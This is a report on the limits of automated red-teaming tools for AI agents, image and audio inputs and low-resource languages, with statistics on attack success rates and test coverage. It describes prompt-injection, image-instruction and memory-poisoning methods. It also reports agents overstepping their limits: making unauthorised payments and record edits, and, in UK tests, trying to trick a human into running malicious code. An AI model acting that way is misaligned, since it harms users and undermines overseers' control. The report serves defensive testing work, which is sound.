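# Gaps in automated red-teaming of AI agents, multimodal inputs and non-English languages

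## How automated red-teaming works and what coverage means

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. AI developers took the idea from cybersecurity. Their red teams usually attack a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes replies to its input) or a product that contains one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares the exercise to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank might give the team lockpicks and rope to test its defenses against burglars, or personnel files to test whether someone could talk their way past the staff, but each test leaves the other weakness unexamined.

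People first red-teamed AI models by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes early efforts at Anthropic, where people attacked models of several sizes and types. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write the test cases, because paying people to write them limits their number and variety. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies from a single chatbot.

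Automated red-teaming uses software to generate or select hostile inputs and score the model's responses. It works best on English text typed to a chatbot. It works less well on agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as an email client or a database. It also works less well on image and audio inputs, and on low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training and testing models.

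### One test from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to test its customer-service assistant, called the target. Someone first writes an objective, which is to get the assistant to disclose another customer's balance.

The attacker then supplies an input. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found the same basic design in all four tools they examined, with two kinds of attacker. One draws prompts from a fixed list prepared in advance. The other is a language model that writes new prompts during the test, sometimes using a description of the target. Many tools package such inputs as probes, each aimed at one kind of failure.

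The target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a simple rule, such as a search for an account number in the reply, or another language model that checks the reply against written criteria. The verdict goes into a report, which usually includes a log of every input and reply and summary figures.

A single-turn attack consists of one message and one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker uses the refusal to revise its approach and sends another message, and the judge also decides whether the conversation should continue. The loop stops when the attack succeeds or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. A fixed list of single messages can't adapt to a refusal, so it will miss a failure that takes six turns to bring about.

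Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran this loop in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They prepared 45 versions of the instructions that tell an attacker what to look for, had one attacker model write 100 attacks from each version, and sent every attack to five targets, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A separate model graded the replies on a ten-point scale, and a grade of six or more counted as a successful attack. Some replies failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyse.

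The bank's test is a jailbreak, in which a user types an input to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read later, such as an email or a web page, while it does a task for an innocent user, rather than prompting the model directly. CSET gives the example of a company assistant that can read and send email and that follows hidden instructions to pass private company data to the attacker.

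An injection test takes more setup than a jailbreak test, which requires little more than a way to send the model text. Testers need an inbox containing a planted message, a task for the agent, and a record of the agent's tool calls (its requests to run a function, such as sending a message). They need the record because the agent's final reply to the user may look ordinary even if the attack succeeded. Some failures involve no attacker, and testers learn little from an injection test about whether the same agent would damage a company's systems while trying to help a well-meaning employee.

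### The attack success rate

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks tried

If the bank's tool tries 5,000 attacks and the judge counts 100 successes, the ASR is 2 percent. The formula is simple, but people disagree about what counts as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates really count goals. A study may try each goal once. It may also try each goal many times and record a success if any attempt works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

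1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41 percent. With a 1 percent chance per attempt and 392 attempts, it is 98 percent. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal and the older one had a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to an older open model, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. Another study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak method does not seem to have added much.

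An attack success rate (ASR) reported without its counting rule is nearly meaningless. The rate also varies between sessions, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends running several sessions before treating it as a benchmark.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a system's relevant failures that a set of tests could reveal. It is separate from the ASR, which can be low even when coverage is very poor. If the bank's assistant discloses balances in 1 percent of typed English attempts but in 40 percent of attempts where the same request arrives as a photographed letter, a text-only tool will report an ASR of about 1 percent. Running the tool ten times as long would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the failures with photographed letters.

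In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, calculates that if 520 independent attacks produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. This limit holds only for attacks drawn from the same pool as the 520. All the system's failures could involve a kind of input that the pool almost never contains but real users send constantly. No number of clean results from the pool would rule this out without independent reason to think that the pool resembles real use.

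The attacks also have to be independent, but they rarely are. Repeats of one prompt resemble each other, and so do rewordings of one request. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics that divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster of similar attacks and ρ measures how closely results within a cluster agree. With clusters of five and ρ at 0.5, 5,000 attacks provide about as much information as 1,667 independent ones. A multi-turn attack in which every message depends on the last counts as one trial.

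Whoever sets up a red-teaming exercise largely decides its coverage in advance. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, only slightly less than the factor of about 1.31 from changing the target model. They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never asked anyone to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

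Nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because nobody has a full list of failures to divide by. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of unsafe situations for agents as unbounded, so it measures what one set of tests misses relative to another. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. It identifies patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to harmful requests, then measures how much of that range a set of prompts activates. Near-copies and harmless prompts should add nothing to the score. The score can help testers choose between two sets of text prompts if they can see inside the model, but it doesn't measure what share of all failures the prompts find.

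Testing misses failures in three ways, and the simplest is that no test for them exists. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A developer who relies on those datasets gets no native-language results for those harms in either language.

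Some tests cannot trigger the failure they are meant to find. For example, an agent that would delete a customer's records cannot do so if the test environment (the tools, data and accounts it acts on during the test) has no delete function. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model already known to have the failure. If the procedure misses the failure in that model, a clean result on the real target is not evidence that the target lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often their tests detect the failure in them.

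In the remaining case, the attack works but the judge scores it incorrectly. A rule that searches for digits will miss a balance written out in words, and a judge that is given only the final reply will miss a payment the agent made three steps earlier.

These misses affect the ASR differently. A missing test is not counted as an attempt or a success, so it leaves the rate unchanged. A test that cannot trigger the failure it targets counts as an attempt but never as a success, so a tool with many such tests makes the target look safer than a smaller tool without them. Successes that the judge overlooks also lower the rate, but judges raise false alarms too, which increase it. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct any of these problems.

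### Why tools sample, and why they sample English

Writing all the missing tests runs into arithmetic. Take an invented plan with 50 objectives, 20 attack techniques and 5 repeats of each pairing:

50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 calls to the target

That covers English text. Now add images and sound, for three input channels, and test in 50 languages:

5,000 × 3 × 50 = 750,000 calls

The multiplication overcounts a little, since some techniques make no sense in audio and some objectives matter in only one country. It also leaves out some model calls, since a ten-turn conversation needs ten calls to the target, and the attacker and the judge are often models that need calls of their own.

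A large company could probably afford 750,000 calls for short chat replies. Running the same number of tests on agents, at five minutes each, would take 62,500 hours, and someone would have to build an environment that resets after every test. Human review may be the tightest limit. Checking one verdict in a hundred by hand means reading 7,500 transcripts, 150 in each of the fifty languages, with a competent reader for every language.

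Published test sets grow in the same way, and their makers cut them back for practical reasons. HolisticBias, a dataset for finding social bias, expands 26 sentence templates into 459,800 test cases. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, has a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions designed to fit the content filters and request limits of commercial models. The subset leaves out questions with highly sensitive keywords, which is a drawback in a safety test.

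Tools therefore have to sample, which means choosing between breadth and depth. If 5,000 calls are spread evenly over the 150 combinations of channel and language, each combination gets 33, which is fewer than the number of objectives. Even on the generous assumption that those 33 attacks are independent, if all of them fail, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 8.7 percent at the same 95 percent confidence. If all 5,000 calls go to English text and every attack fails, the same assumption lowers that limit to 0.06 percent, but the result applies only to English text.

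Most testers have focused on English text, for which material already existed. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 113 were in English only and another 16 combined English with other languages. The dataset with the most languages covered 106 through automatic translation from English. The review excluded image and audio datasets. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing.

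Automated red-teaming focuses on English text partly because of who builds the tests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces the datasets overwhelmingly to institutions in the Global North. Convenience also plays a part. Software can easily vary, store and search text, and a rule that recognises English refusals by their wording doesn't work on refusals in Hausa. New datasets then carry the same focus forward by reusing older ones. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023.

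## What current tools cover, by their own documentation

Testers usually run their datasets through a tool that someone else built, and the easiest way to find out which tests are missing is to read the tool's documentation. Documentation can't show how well the listed tests work. But if a company states that its tool handles only text, readers can conclude without testing it that the tool won't find failures with photographed letters.

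garak, a free scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, comes closest to a ready-made set of tests. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, which describes version 0.18.0, lists more than 190 probes, including a few for agents, images and audio. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a toolkit for building attacks. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, which accompanies version 1.2.1, it includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. Microsoft also offers the AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that runs PyRIT's attacks and reports an ASR. Despite its name, this service is the attacker, and its targets can be plain models or agents. It belongs to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Promptfoo is an open-source testing tool that now belongs to OpenAI.

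When a company says its tool "supports" audio or agents, the user may still have a lot of work to do. A ready test includes an attack and a judge, so the user only has to point it at a target. A component does one step, such as turning text into speech, and the user supplies the rest. Support for other languages usually means that software translates tests people wrote in English.

| Tool | Area | What it offers | Kind of support | Version or date |
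|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Agents | Attacks on each of an agent's tools | Ready test in English, off by default | 0.18.0 |
| garak | Images | Instructions written in a picture | Ready test, judged in English | 0.18.0 |
| garak | Sound | Spoken instructions | Ready test in English, off by default | 0.18.0 |
| garak | Other languages | Existing probes passed through a translator | Translation of English tests | Google Translate option added in 0.12.0 |
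| PyRIT | Agents | Parts for planting hostile text and then querying an agent | Component | Undated guide |
| PyRIT | Images and sound | Converters that read, alter or produce media files | Component | 0.14.0, May 2026 |
| PyRIT | Other languages | Converters that translate prompts and replies | Translation, which the user assembles | 0.14.0, May 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Sound | Conversion of text tests into speech, with a choice of language | Component that works on existing text tests | Undated guide |
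| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Agents | Tests for data leaks, prohibited actions and departures from the task | Ready tests for some agents on Foundry | Preview, November 2025 |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Images and sound | Nothing | None | December 2025 |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Other languages | Nothing for data leaks or prohibited actions | None for those two risks | December 2025 |

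### Ready tests in garak

A standard garak scan runs only the probes that its developers have marked as active. They have not marked the agent probe (agent_breaker) or the audio probe as active, so a company that scans its agent with the default settings will get no results from either. Users have to know that these probes exist and request them.

According to garak's documentation, the user of the agent_breaker probe first describes the agent's purpose and tools in a file. If the file lists no tools, the probe prompts the agent to list them. A separate attacker model then analyzes each tool for a way to misuse it and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the attacker model uses the agent's reply to improve it. It makes up to five attempts per tool and stops when one succeeds.

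This design requires little from the user, but it limits what the probe can find. If the agent leaves a tool out of its answer, the probe will not test that tool. Every attempt starts a new conversation, so the probe can't find a failure that builds up over several turns. The attacker model also talks to the agent to check whether an attack worked, and the agent may describe an action it never took.

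Five failed attacks on a tool are weak evidence that it is safe. Even if the attacks were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They are not independent, because the attacker model bases each attack on the ones before it.

The image probe tests whether a model trained to refuse typed requests will follow instructions written in a picture. Gong, Ran and colleagues devised the method, called FigStep. garak checks the reply for particular English strings that should appear if the model followed the instructions. A model that complied in different words, or in French, could therefore pass.

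Garak's documentation describes a single audio probe, which is in English. It plays spoken instructions to the model and tests whether they can make the model disregard its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it.

garak handles other languages by translation. As garak's *Translation Support* explains, the user chooses a target language and a translator. The options in garak's *langservice* include commercial services such as DeepL and models that run on the user's own computer. This is a cheap way to get a lot of tests, since one translator can convert many existing probes. The results depend on the translator, though, and translation software tends to be weakest in low-resource languages, where the missing tests are. A translated probe also asks about whatever the English original asked about. Translating the whole collection into Hausa would not add a single test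 about a scam or a slur that exists only in Hausa.

### Components in PyRIT and Promptfoo

PyRIT covers more kinds of input than garak but leaves more work to the user. Its converters change a prompt before it reaches the target. Microsoft's *Converters* lists 82, of which 63 turn text into other text. The other 19 involve images, audio, video or documents. Seven alter an image and five alter a recording, for example by changing its speed or adding an echo. Others turn text into speech or place it in a picture, a PDF or a Word file.

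A converter has no objective or judge. In Microsoft's demonstration of translation, PyRIT translates a harmless English question into French, sends it to a model and translates the answer back into English. It then reports the outcome as undetermined because nobody has configured a scorer (PyRIT's name for a judge). Translating the reply lets an English-speaking tester, or a judge that works best in English, assess a conversation in another language, but an error in either translation can change the verdict.

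PyRIT also has ready-made tests, which Microsoft calls scenarios. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, written before version 1.0, lists nine, on topics such as harmful content, jailbreaks, leaks and scams. None of their names refers to tool use, images, sound or a particular language, though a scenario could still involve these.

To test an agent with PyRIT, the user has to build the test from PyRIT's components. Microsoft describes how these could be combined to test an indirect prompt injection. PyRIT sends the hostile text to a storage account, then prompts a model or application that reads from that account, and a scorer assesses the result. The user has to provide the storage, the agent and the connection between them. The Cloud Security Alliance's hands-on evaluation, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, also found limits in PyRIT's ability to track an agent's state and analyse its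 behaviour over long tasks.

PyRIT can operate a web browser to send prompts to an application through its web page when it has no programming interface. This does not, by itself, test what happens when an agent browses the web and reads hostile pages.

*Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as vsriramdas (2026), describes PyRIT as supplying the components "but not the glue". It proposes a wrapper, which is software that selects PyRIT's parts from a settings file, runs the attacks and decides whether a release may go ahead. According to the post, a team with this wrapper could start scanning its agents in an afternoon. But the wrapper treats the agent much like a chatbot, sending it prompts and having a language model score each response. The steps in the post do not include recording tool calls, so a team could follow this plan and get a passing result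 without knowing whether its agent had sent an email it should not have.

Promptfoo's audio feature is easier to use because it starts from tests the user already has. Promptfoo's *Audio Jailbreaking* describes a strategy that converts a text prompt into speech, with a setting for the language. One of its purposes is to check whether a spoken request gets past filters that scan only text. Testers can run the same request in both forms and compare the results. But the spoken tests have the same objectives as the typed ones, so they won't cover a risk that exists only in audio, such as a model responding to a speaker's tone of voice.

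### The documented limits of Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent

Microsoft documents the limits of its AI Red Teaming Agent in unusual detail. The fullest list dates from December 2025, and Microsoft may have lifted some of the limits since. At that time, the service handled only text. Most of its 24 attack strategies disguised a prompt with ciphers, encodings or unusual characters. None of them translated prompts, although PyRIT can.

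One of the service's three risk categories specific to agents was the leaking of sensitive data. The service gives the agent invented financial, medical and personal records through mock tools (stand-ins that return prepared data) and tries to get the agent to reveal them. It then searches for text in the format of such a record, so it can miss a leak in any other form. Each test is a single message in English. The tests don't cover leaks from the agent's memory or the model's training data.

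Tests for prohibited actions are based on a policy that the user supplies and descriptions of the agent's tools. Microsoft's sample policy bans some actions outright, such as social scoring. It allows financial transactions if a person approves them, and file deletions if the agent discloses what it will do and gets confirmation. Each test is also a single English message. One message is enough to test whether an agent deletes a file without asking, but testing whether it would accept a vague or misleading answer as permission requires a second.

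The remaining category, task adherence, covers whether the agent reaches the user's goal, follows the rules and uses its tools correctly. Microsoft lists no English-only or single-turn limit for it. The service also included multi-turn strategies, so not all of its testing was limited to a single turn.

To test indirect prompt injection, the service pairs a harmless user request with mock tool output that contains an attack. It then checks whether the agent leaks data, takes a prohibited action or abandons its task. This gives users a ready-made test for a serious risk, which few could easily build themselves. But the mock tools could only return data, not imitate actions. A mock inbox can deliver a planted email, for example, but a realistic mock payment tool would also have to accept a payment and then show a lower balance. Microsoft also limited the attacks to avoid real damage, because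 it did not have a fully locked-down sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely).

The service supported two types of agent hosted on Foundry, but not Foundry's workflow agents or any agent hosted elsewhere. It supported calls to tools from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Function calls, with which an agent runs code that its own developers wrote, were not on the supported list. If the bank's assistant looked up balances through a function that the bank's engineers wrote, the service would not support testing that step, which matters most for the bank's objective.

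The service also did not support browser automation, computer use (in which an agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard), or calls from one agent to another. An agent that browses the web constantly reads text written by strangers, which makes it an obvious target for indirect prompt injection.

All the runs simulate attackers, so they don't measure harm that an agent causes in ordinary use. The judge is a language model that can raise false alarms, so Microsoft advises people to review the results before acting on them. The agent-specific tests run only in Microsoft's cloud, where the service removes hostile inputs from the results to spare staff from reading them, so a reviewer may have to assess a reply without seeing the input that provoked it.

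Coverage also depended on the customer's version of Foundry. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the older portal still described a text-only service with the same general limits and listed no agent-specific risks.

### When the features arrived

Tests beyond English text are recent. Gong and colleagues say their image method was added to garak in May 2024. Microsoft (2025) released the first preview of its AI Red Teaming Agent on 4 April 2025 and described the recommended attacks as single-turn. In July 2025, garak added an audio probe, while Microsoft's service still supported only single-turn text, according to *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*. Microsoft (2025) announced tests for agent-specific risks on 25 November 2025.

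Development sped up in 2026. AppSec Santa, a site that covers security software, dates garak 0.14.0 to February, and NVIDIA has since released version 0.18.0. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March, so a company whose models are frequent targets now owns one of the tools people use to test them. PyRIT reached version 1.0 on 24 July and version 1.1 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consulting firm Rubinlake. The 1.0 release renamed core concepts and removed older interfaces, so users have to adapt scripts written for earlier versions. A team that builds its own agent or audio test from a tool's components takes on the easily overlooked work of maintaining it.

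These dates show when a feature first appeared, which can be long before it covers much. garak had an image probe in 2024, but it tested only one way of putting instructions in a picture, a small sample of possible image attacks. The audio module has a single probe, which covers similarly few audio attacks.

Microsoft took a different approach with Rampart, a free framework built on PyRIT for the engineers who develop an agent. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced it on 20 May. Engineers write safety tests in the same form as their other software tests and can run them whenever they change the agent. Rampart's judges can examine which tools the agent called and what side effects followed. Its most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection through material such as documents, emails and support tickets.

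A model may behave differently each time, so Rampart can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft gives the example of 80 percent, which an agent could meet while failing one run in five. That failure rate might be tolerable for a badly worded calendar entry but not for a payment. Rampart supplies attack strategies and scoring, but the team has to connect its agent and write the scenarios. Engineers can turn a failure found by a human red team into a permanent test that catches the problem if it returns, but they have to think of or discover other failures before Rampart can test for them.

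## Why testing an agent needs a realistic environment

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have during a test, so the test will miss that failure. Test environments can hide failures in other ways too.

Suppose the bank's assistant can look up accounts, read customers' emails and transfer money, and testers want to know whether a planted email could make it pay a stranger. They run the attack and no money moves. The assistant may have recognised the email as hostile. But the payment tool may have been broken, the customer in the email may not have existed, or the test account may have had no right to make payments. Any of those faults would have prevented the payment whether or not the assistant was safe.

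### What the environment needs

The tools have to respond to what the agent does, which Microsoft's mock tools could not. An assistant that transfers $500, then checks the account and finds the balance unchanged, may send the money again, or report an error and stop. Testers can't infer from either reaction what it would do at a real bank.

Real tools also fail, and a test that uses a simulated tool that always works will miss problems that start with an error message. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide for people who secure AI systems, recommends testing what an agent does when a tool returns an error, when a task is only partly complete, and when the conversation fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

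The records have to be plausible and agree with each other. A customer number in an email must match a customer in the database, who needs an account, a balance and some past payments. Realistic records matter even when nobody is attacking the agent. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, used 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and web automation to examine whether agents leak sensitive data while carrying out harmless requests. An agent that summarises a complaint can copy someone's medical details into the summary only if the complaint contains them, so testers who used records without such details would miss the problem.

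The agent's permissions should match the ones it will have in use. If testers give it an administrator's account because that is easier to set up, they will find failures that the bank's access controls would have blocked. If its account can't make payments, every payment attack will fail.

Even when the permissions are right, an attack can fail either because the model refused to make the payment or because the access controls blocked its attempt. The bank needs to know which happened, because it may replace the model next year and keep the controls. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the controls separately by sending forbidden tool calls directly to the system meant to block them, without involving a model. It also warns that a rule written only in the system prompt offers no enforced protection against injection.

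Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker could plant a false note in one session that leads to a payment in a later one. Testers will find this attack only if they run at least two sessions and leave the memory intact between them.

After each full test, though, testers have to reset everything to its starting state, including the memory. For example, an attack might get an agent to delete a customer's record every time the record is there. If testers run it 100 times without resetting the database, the first run deletes the record and the other 99 have nothing to delete. The tool then reports an ASR of 1 percent, when it would have been 100 percent with resets.

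Finally, testers need both a log of every tool call, with its inputs and results in order, and a copy of the databases at the end of the test, because either can mislead on its own. If an agent reads 500 customers' balances for no good reason, the final databases won't show it. A log of attempted calls can look alarming even though the access controls refused them all. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a June 2026 paper on a system called AgentCanary that argues for measuring safety everywhere an agent acts: its tool calls, its memory, the files it produces and any lasting changes to the system.

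Sometimes the environment also needs people, real or simulated, because an agent can't try to trick someone in a test that gives it nobody to contact. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code.

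### What an agent says and what it does

Many testers don't have such a log and judge the agent by its replies. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, examined this problem in its June 2026 evaluation of PyRIT. The evaluators targeted OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with PyRIT and compared its features with the Alliance's own guide to red-teaming agents. PyRIT handled the conversational work well: it could send prompts in bulk, adapt an attack over several turns, score the replies and keep a full record of them. But it doesn't run the agent or, by itself, observe which tools the agent calls.

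A companion article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), gives the example of an agent that replies, "I will disable the firewall." PyRIT can capture and score that sentence, but it doesn't check whether the agent then called a firewall function, ran a command or changed a permission.

A judge that reads only an agent's reply can score the test wrongly in either direction. An agent might say it will disable the firewall when it has no tool for doing so, and the judge would record a successful attack. Another agent might disable the firewall and then write a refusal, and the judge would record a pass.

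In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents built with two software kits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), often made harmful tool calls first and refused afterwards. The researchers suspect that the kits encourage a model to issue several calls in a batch, which leaves it little chance to reason about the consequences of each one. Two other agents in the study, Claude Code and OpenClaw, make their calls one at a time.

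*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured how often models that refuse unsafe requests in chat also refuse them when they can call tools. The researchers tested five models with 2,304 prompts that varied the subject, the scenario, the system's instructions and whether the model was chatting or choosing an action. Models with tools made unsafe calls that they had refused to help with in chat, in the worst cases for 66 percent of the refused requests.

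A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools, so the study gives little support for running chat tests and adjusting the results for agents. The researchers also looked inside the models for the signal that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of the five, the signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. However, when the researchers artificially restored the signal, only a minority of the unsafe calls went away in four of the five models. Most of those models' corrections came from dropping the call rather than making a safe one. Having tools seems to produce unsafe behaviour that a weakened refusal signal doesn't explain.

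The Cloud Security Alliance rated PyRIT's support at over 95 percent for core red-teaming, 80 percent for testing an agent's responses to prompts and 40 percent for checking the behaviour of the whole agent system. It doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures, so they are best read as rough judgments. The individual gaps are more informative. For example, PyRIT tests one target at a time, so testing how several agents coordinate requires extra code.

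PyRIT's tests of memory and permissions are also conversations. To test memory poisoning, for example, the evaluators plan to have PyRIT send messages that falsely claim something was authorised earlier. An agent could reject all of these messages and still act on a false entry in its stored notes, because it has no reason to distrust its own notes as it would a stranger's claim.

The plan includes 20 prompts for memory poisoning and 20 for tool misuse, and a judge decides whether the agent refused each one. The Alliance suggests that a well-guarded model would refuse more than 95 percent of the time and that fewer than 5 percent of attacks would succeed. Twenty prompts are too few to show this, even if refusals reliably indicated what the agent would do. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would take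 59 such attacks, all failing, to bring that limit below 5 percent.

The Alliance recommends using PyRIT for the prompts and connecting the agent to software that records its actual tool calls, so testers can compare them with the agent's replies. Microsoft's Rampart does this for teams that write their own tests.

### Missing records in a test of agent_breaker

Even a complete record of tool calls is of little use if the calls have nothing to act on. On 2 December 2026, Red Hat's developer site published an evaluation of agent_breaker, the garak probe that attacks each of an agent's tools. The evaluation covered agents for customer support, travel booking and medical records. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026), a software-testing podcast episode, summarises the results.

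When the test allowed 10 requests, 84.6 percent of the tool calls were invalid, compared with 55.8 percent when it allowed 50. Of the invalid calls, 98.1 percent failed because a patient or customer number was missing. The higher limit probably helped because it gave the attacker more chances to find a valid number.

An agent that can't find the patient never has to decide whether it may change the patient's record. When the runs with the higher limit returned valid data, the agents violated policy 79 percent of the time. In one medical run, someone posing as a doctor got the agent to save a clinical note to a health record without a clinician's approval.

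A rough calculation shows how much the missing numbers could distort the ASR. Suppose that the 79 percent applies to each valid call. At the higher limit, 44.2 percent of the calls were valid, so violations would make up this share of all calls:

0.442 × 0.79 ≈ 35 percent

At the lower limit, only 15.4 percent were valid. If the agents misbehaved as often when they had valid data, the figure would be 12 percent. A company that ran the shorter test would think its agent was about three times safer, though its behaviour hadn't changed.

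The easy remedy is to put valid records in the test system and give the attacker some of their numbers, as AI in Testing Daily recommends. But this assumes the attacker would have those numbers. A customer knows their own account number and a dishonest employee may know thousands, but a stranger may have to guess. Testers who give every attacker a full list will learn what the agent does once someone has the numbers, but they will still need to find out how hard the numbers are to get.

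The evaluation also compared two ways of scoring an attack, a language model's verdict and the evidence in the agent's database. According to garak's documentation, the probe's judge model receives the agent's reply, the attack, the tool under attack and a description of the suspected weakness. It doesn't receive the contents of the database. In the evaluation, the judge was Google's Gemma 4 31B. Its verdicts disagreed with the database evidence in 668 of 1,237 cases (54 percent), about as often as random yes-or-no guesses would have.

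AI in Testing Daily doesn't report how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed attacks, so it is unclear whether the judge made the ASR too high or too low. The missing records might explain some of the disagreements. An agent that agrees to alter a record and then can't find it has complied with the attacker, and a judge could reasonably call that a success even though nothing in the database changed. Testers would have to decide whether such an attempt counts even if they had a better judge.

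A database check also has limits. Someone has to specify in advance which change would count as a successful attack, and the check misses attacks that leave the database unchanged, such as when an agent reads a patient's diagnosis aloud to a stranger. But checking the database is a much more reliable way to tell whether the agent saved an unauthorised note than asking a model that has only read the conversation.

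### Static environments and fuller ones

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of tests for comparing how well agents resist prompt injection. Its creators called it "a dynamic environment", but Chen and colleagues, who built the newer DTap platform, describe it as static. They say its tools are simplified stand-ins and its attacks are malicious instructions appended to prepared tool output. Because DTap is a rival, they have an interest in emphasizing the difference.

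Fixed tests are cheap to run, and because every agent faces the same attacks, two laboratories can compare their results. But a good score doesn't establish general safety. tianpan.co's *Red-Teaming AI Agents* (2026), a blog post, cites an AgentDojo evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, in which baseline attacks succeeded against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. That figure covers only attacks written without seeing how this model responds, so it doesn't show that the model is robust to attacks adapted to it.

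Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks create a false sense of security because they use predefined behaviours and attacks that don't adapt. They also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, which means that the scores are too high to distinguish a strong model from a slightly stronger one.

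DTap has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including finance, travel, customer service and medicine. They imitate services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, with a working interface and a database behind it. The agent calls tools with the same names, descriptions and input formats as the real ones. If it sends a payment in the simulated PayPal, the payment goes through without moving real money.

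Chen and colleagues fill the environments by inventing people and generating data to match, such as emails that suit a person's job and contacts. Testers can replay an attack exactly because they can return an environment to any saved state and the same action always has the same effect. They can also run many copies of an environment at once.

The platform includes an automated attacker. A tester gives it a malicious goal, and it looks up what worked for similar goals before choosing where to place the attack. It can place the attack in the user's message, a tool's description, a skill (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) or material such as an email. After each attempt, a program checks the environment to see whether the attack achieved its goal, such as making a payment go through. If the attack failed, another judge reviews what the agent did to work out why,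 because the attack needs a different change if the agent never opened the planted email than if it read the email and refused.

A realistic environment allows attacks that a single piece of planted text can't reproduce. In one test, the attacker spread harmless-looking items across several applications, and the agent made an unauthorised payment after combining them. Checking each item separately would have revealed little wrong.

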